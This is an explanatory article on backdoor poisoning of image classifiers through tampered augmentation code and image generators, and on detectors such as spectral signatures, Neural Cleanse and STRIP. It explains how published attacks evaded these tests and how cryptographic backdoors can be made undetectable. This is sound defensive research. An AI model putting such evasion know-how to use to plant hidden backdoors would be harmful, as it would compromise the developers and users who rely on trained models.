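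The attack on Ultralytics, a popular object-detection library, was harder to prevent. In December 2024, an attacker got a cryptocurrency miner into several releases. The project's own automated build system produced the first of these, so a signature from that system would have been valid. The miner was missing from the public source code, so someone who read only that code would have found nothing wrong. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported PyPI packages that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services and hid data-stealing code inside model files.

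These attackers wanted data or computing power. No publicly documented attack outside research appears to have used augmentation code or an image generator to plant a backdoor in a model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a backdoor may cause no symptoms until the attacker uses it, whereas a cryptocurrency miner slows the computer down, which someone may notice.

A more direct test is to run the augmentation code and a trusted reference version on the same images, labels and random seeds, and compare the outputs. If the code is an exact copy, the resulting images and labels should match, apart from rounding. A program can compare thousands of images, though very few may be needed. In *Flareon*'s main experiments, the tampered routine altered 80% of the images in each batch, so comparing two random images would miss the tampering only about 4% of the time.

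The comparison can also raise false alarms, because a legitimate update that draws one extra random number changes every later transform. The comparison needs a trustworthy reference, which may not exist for a new augmentation method. It should use batches from the real training run, since code can behave differently in a test.

An image generator is harder to check, because nobody can read its weights like source code. A matching hash shows that the developer has the publisher's file, but the publisher may be the attacker. A difference between the generator's images and those of a trusted generator doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because honest fine-tuning also changes the images. The developer can find out who trained the generator and on what data, and then has to examine the images it produces.

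Official guidance focuses mostly on the origin and integrity of data. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several allied agencies advised organisations to track where their AI data comes from and to use checksums and digital signatures to detect changes. These methods work well for stored data, but augmentation changes images on purpose, so a checksum can expose a tampered batch only if the developer can recompute what the batch should have been.

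### Augmented batches

People have to check labels by eye only when a program has no trusted labels to compare them with, as with generated images. They usually check a random sample. If a share p of the examples have wrong labels, the chance that n random checks find none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of labels are wrong, checking 300 random labels will miss all the wrong ones about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). In general, if a fraction p of labels is wrong, it takes about 3/p checks to reduce the chance of missing them all to 5%.

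A backdoor may require poisoning fewer than 1% of the training examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted one in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 250 mislabelled images, 0.5% of the training set, and it worked on about 90% of images containing the trigger. A random sample of 300 training images would have a 22% chance of including none of those 250, and reducing that chance to 5% would require a sample of about 600.

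The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong label. If the reviewer recognises each one with probability d, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ. With p = 1% and d = 80%, 300 checks find nothing about 9% of the time. A clean-label attack has no wrong labels to recognise, so d is zero and the reviewer will find nothing, however many labels they check.

The images from the tampered generator in *Data-Chain Backdoor* would therefore pass such an audit unless the reviewer spotted the trigger itself, which participants in the InvLBA study could not do.

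### Training data

Some tests look for poisoned examples by examining how a trained network represents them. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, passes every training image through it, and records the outputs of one of its later layers. The outputs for each image are a list of numbers, called its features. Poisoned images may look ordinary but still have unusual features, because the network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger.

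The spectral signatures method, introduced by Tran and colleagues, examines one class at a time. It calculates the average features of the class, R̄, and finds the direction v in which the features vary most. Image i, with features Rᵢ, then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R_i - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

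Suppose 5% of the images labelled "airplane" are poisoned. Along one direction the clean images centre on 0 and the poisoned ones on 12, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The class average is 0.6, so a typical clean image scores about 0.6² = 0.36 and a typical poisoned one about 11.4² = 130. The poisoned images also raise the variance in this direction to 7.8, so the method picks it. If the clean images had a variance of 9 in some other direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ, the method would pick that one and rank the images by background.

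Tran and colleagues prove that the poisoned images stand out if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. In the example, the squared distance is 144, which exceeds the required 120. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, the requirement would be 600, so the condition is harder to meet when poisoned images are rare.

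On CIFAR-10, the method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, even without the flips and shifts that move the trigger. The network's training apparently makes the trigger stand out.

The method discards clean images, because the developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and the published procedure removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If 250 images are poisoned, at least 3,500 of the removed images are clean, or 7% of the original training set.

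It can also fail completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images among the 800 in the target class. The method flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned, although the researchers had specified which class to examine. A random pick of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones on average. The poisoned images were evidently not outliers in that class.

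*SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the method to identify suspicious samples, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it for models that process computer code. In the second paper's experiments, every attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The paper also warns that the attacks could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model to the clean one.

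Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), uses similar features but sorts each class into two groups of similar images. In a poisoned airplane class, one group should contain the genuine airplanes and the other the relabelled images. The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the developer needs a way to judge whether they indicate poisoning.

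Chen and colleagues offer three tests. One compares group sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned images formed a smaller group. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. An image at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 10 from the other scores (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. The average score across images is low when the two groups are really one, and Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

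The remaining method is to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. If the group contains 300 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 20 of them as speed limits and 280 as stop signs, the labels are probably wrong. But in a clean-label attack, the new network should mostly agree with the labels, because they are correct.

Chen and colleagues report that the algorithm separated poisoned from legitimate examples more than 99% of the time. But according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the features don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used the silhouette score to look for images with triggers that worked on untampered networks.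 Scores overlapped between sets with and without such images, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers.

Both tests assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class, which is risky if half of the class comes from one generator. They also require access to the poisoned images. If the backdoor comes from augmentation code, the stored dataset is clean, so the developer has to save the augmented batches during training and test those.

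### The trained model

Other tests need only the finished model and some clean images, so they can be used on a downloaded network whose training data are unavailable. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues try to reconstruct the trigger. If a small sticker makes the model label any picture "airplane", a search for the smallest change with that effect should find something about as small as the sticker. For a class without a backdoor, the smallest such change should be much larger.

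The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathrm{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, c\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is low when the altered images x are classified as class c, and the second keeps the mask small. The program repeats the search for every class and looks for a class whose mask is unusually small.

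Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each mask's distance from the median by the result to get an anomaly index. The mask of size 20 has an index of 80/14.8 = 5.4, which is above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags that class. The mask of size 80 has an index of 1.3, which is below the threshold.

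Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. Identifying the target class was less reliable. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the program flagged the true target and 23 classes that were not targets. Searching all the classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a faster version.

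The reconstructed trigger doesn't always resemble the attacker's. For two of the networks, it was in a different part of the image and less than a fifth of the size, but it activated the same backdoor. The search assumes that most classes are clean and that a small patch can activate the backdoor. A patch that works on a clean network would cause a false alarm. NIST's indistinguishability result suggests that it may not be possible to tell from the behaviour alone where it came from.

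Fine-pruning is meant to disable a backdoor without first checking whether one exists. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that some backdoors use neurons, the individual units of a network, that are nearly inactive on clean images. The developer runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by average activity, and removes the least active ones until accuracy drops by a set amount. The first neurons removed usually do nothing, the next ones tend to serve the backdoor, and after that accuracy on clean images begins to fall.

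Pruning that reduced accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues then built an attack that pruning did not remove, so they added fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. In the best case, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean data by only 0.4 points. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on their own traffic-sign network, the network's accuracy fell rapidly.

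*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input while the model is in use. It blends the incoming image with many other images, one at a time, and compares the model's predictions for the blends. If a clean picture of an 8 is blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model may give four different answers. If the 8 carries a strong trigger for the class "7", the model tends to predict "7" every time.

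The program measures this variation by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of predictions for each class. Four different predictions give an entropy of 2 bits, and four identical predictions give 0. (The actual method uses the model's probabilities instead of counting predictions.) The program flags an input as suspicious if its entropy is unusually low.

With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, it made no errors of either kind in most tests. The method relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture, and it can't detect a backdoor until someone submits an input containing the trigger.

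| Test | What the developer needs | What it assumes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The poisoned training set | Poisoned images are a distinct minority of their class | A list of images to remove |
| Activation clustering | The poisoned training set | Poisoned images form a smaller, separate group | A suspicious group |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and clean images | A small patch activates the backdoor, and most classes are clean | A target class and an approximate trigger |
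| Fine-pruning | The model and clean images | The backdoor uses neurons that clean images rarely activate | An altered model, with no verdict |
| STRIP | The model in use and clean images | The trigger works on any image | Rejected inputs |

### Results against augmentation attacks

Published augmentation attacks have passed several of these tests. *Flareon* reports that its backdoor withstood fine-pruning and that STRIP and Neural Cleanse failed to detect its standard version. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports that its backdoored classifiers passed Neural Cleanse on all three datasets tested. In the same paper, DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean triggers out of training images, lowered attack success by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the attack still worked on between 51% and 82% of triggered images.

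The researchers who designed the attacks also ran these tests, and they had little incentive to get the defences working. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how often. But the 2025 review of backdoor defences discussed earlier reached a similar conclusion from its own tests.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, and inspecting or repairing models as ways to deal with backdoors. According to the taxonomy, researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. It also cites work in which spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against clean-label attacks on malware classifiers.

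### Base rates

When few models are backdoored, most of the models a test flags can be clean, even if its error rates are low. For example, if 1% of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, would have a backdoor.

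In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only 1.8% of the models the same detector flags will have one. A single alarm therefore isn't proof of a backdoor, but it is a good reason to investigate. When one model in 100 has a backdoor, an alarm raises the probability from 1% to 15%, and passing the test lowers it to about 0.1%.

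The developer could run a second detector with the same error rates on the 585 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would flag 81 of the backdoored models and about 25 of the clean ones, so 77% of the models that both detectors flag would have a backdoor. Real detectors often share assumptions, for example that the trigger is a small patch, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which would lower that percentage.

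The 90% is usually the most uncertain figure, because a published detection rate applies to the attacks that the researchers tested. If the detector flags models with a newer kind of backdoor only as often as clean ones, s equals f, and the probability stays at 1% whether or not the detector flags the model.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of individual inputs. If a service processes a million images a day and ten of them carry a trigger, a detector like STRIP with a 1% false-rejection rate wrongly rejects about 10,000 clean images to catch those ten.

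### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable even in principle, given standard assumptions in cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, and sell this service to applicants.

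Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. The tampered model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature. If exactly one 128-bit value were valid for a given application, a random guess would have about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of activating the backdoor. They prove that someone who can only query the original and tampered models can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ, so accuracy tests can't reveal the backdoor. This guarantee does not cover someone who inspects the model's internals, where the signature check might be visible.

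Their second construction withstands such an inspection. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that initialise training. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to the complete model and its training data. Spectral signatures would also fail, unless they could solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

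The result depends on that belief, and it applies to specific learning methods: random Fourier features, which feed randomly chosen waves of the input into a simple classifier, and a network with one hidden layer of random units. It shows that no detector can work against every backdoor in every kind of model, but not that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a ResNet, or that tampered augmentation code gives enough control to do so. One countermeasure is for the customer to supply the random numbers. Shumailov and colleagues similarly call for batches to be selected with randomness of known origin.

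Backdoors that come only from poisoned labels can't be hidden in this way. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct the rule that defines the trigger, given the model and as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The same training that taught the original model to recognise the trigger will teach another model to recognise it from a similar set of labelled examples. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails as well.

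Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The proof is of limited use to a developer with only a vague suspicion, because it assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the training images, control the randomness of training or edit the weights. The rotation attack on augmentation code seems to fall within its scope, but the tampered version of AugMix doesn't, because it optimises its images.

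### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a model should return 3x for every x, but an attacker has made it return 100 when x = 5. To find the correct answer at 5, the developer picks a random number r, queries the model at 5 + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With r = 2, this gives the correct result, 21 − 6 = 15, without querying the model at 5. If the model is wrong on 1% of random queries, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and taking the median result over several values of r makes an error even less likely.

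This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that links each input to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. No comparable rule is known for photographs. For example, a developer couldn't work out the label of a frog picture by treating it as the difference between two random photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

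The 2022 paper analyses adding random noise to every input and combining the predictions, a defence that is easier to apply to images. It works only if the developer knows an upper limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, and enough noise to disrupt a large trigger may make the classifier useless on clean images. The signature-based backdoor can also survive further training.

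A more reliable option for a developer who has clean data and trusted augmentation code is to discard the suspect model and train a new one from scratch. This removes a backdoor planted by the old code or generator, even if no test could have found it. The developer has to run training again and, if the generator was the suspect, give up whatever accuracy its images had added.
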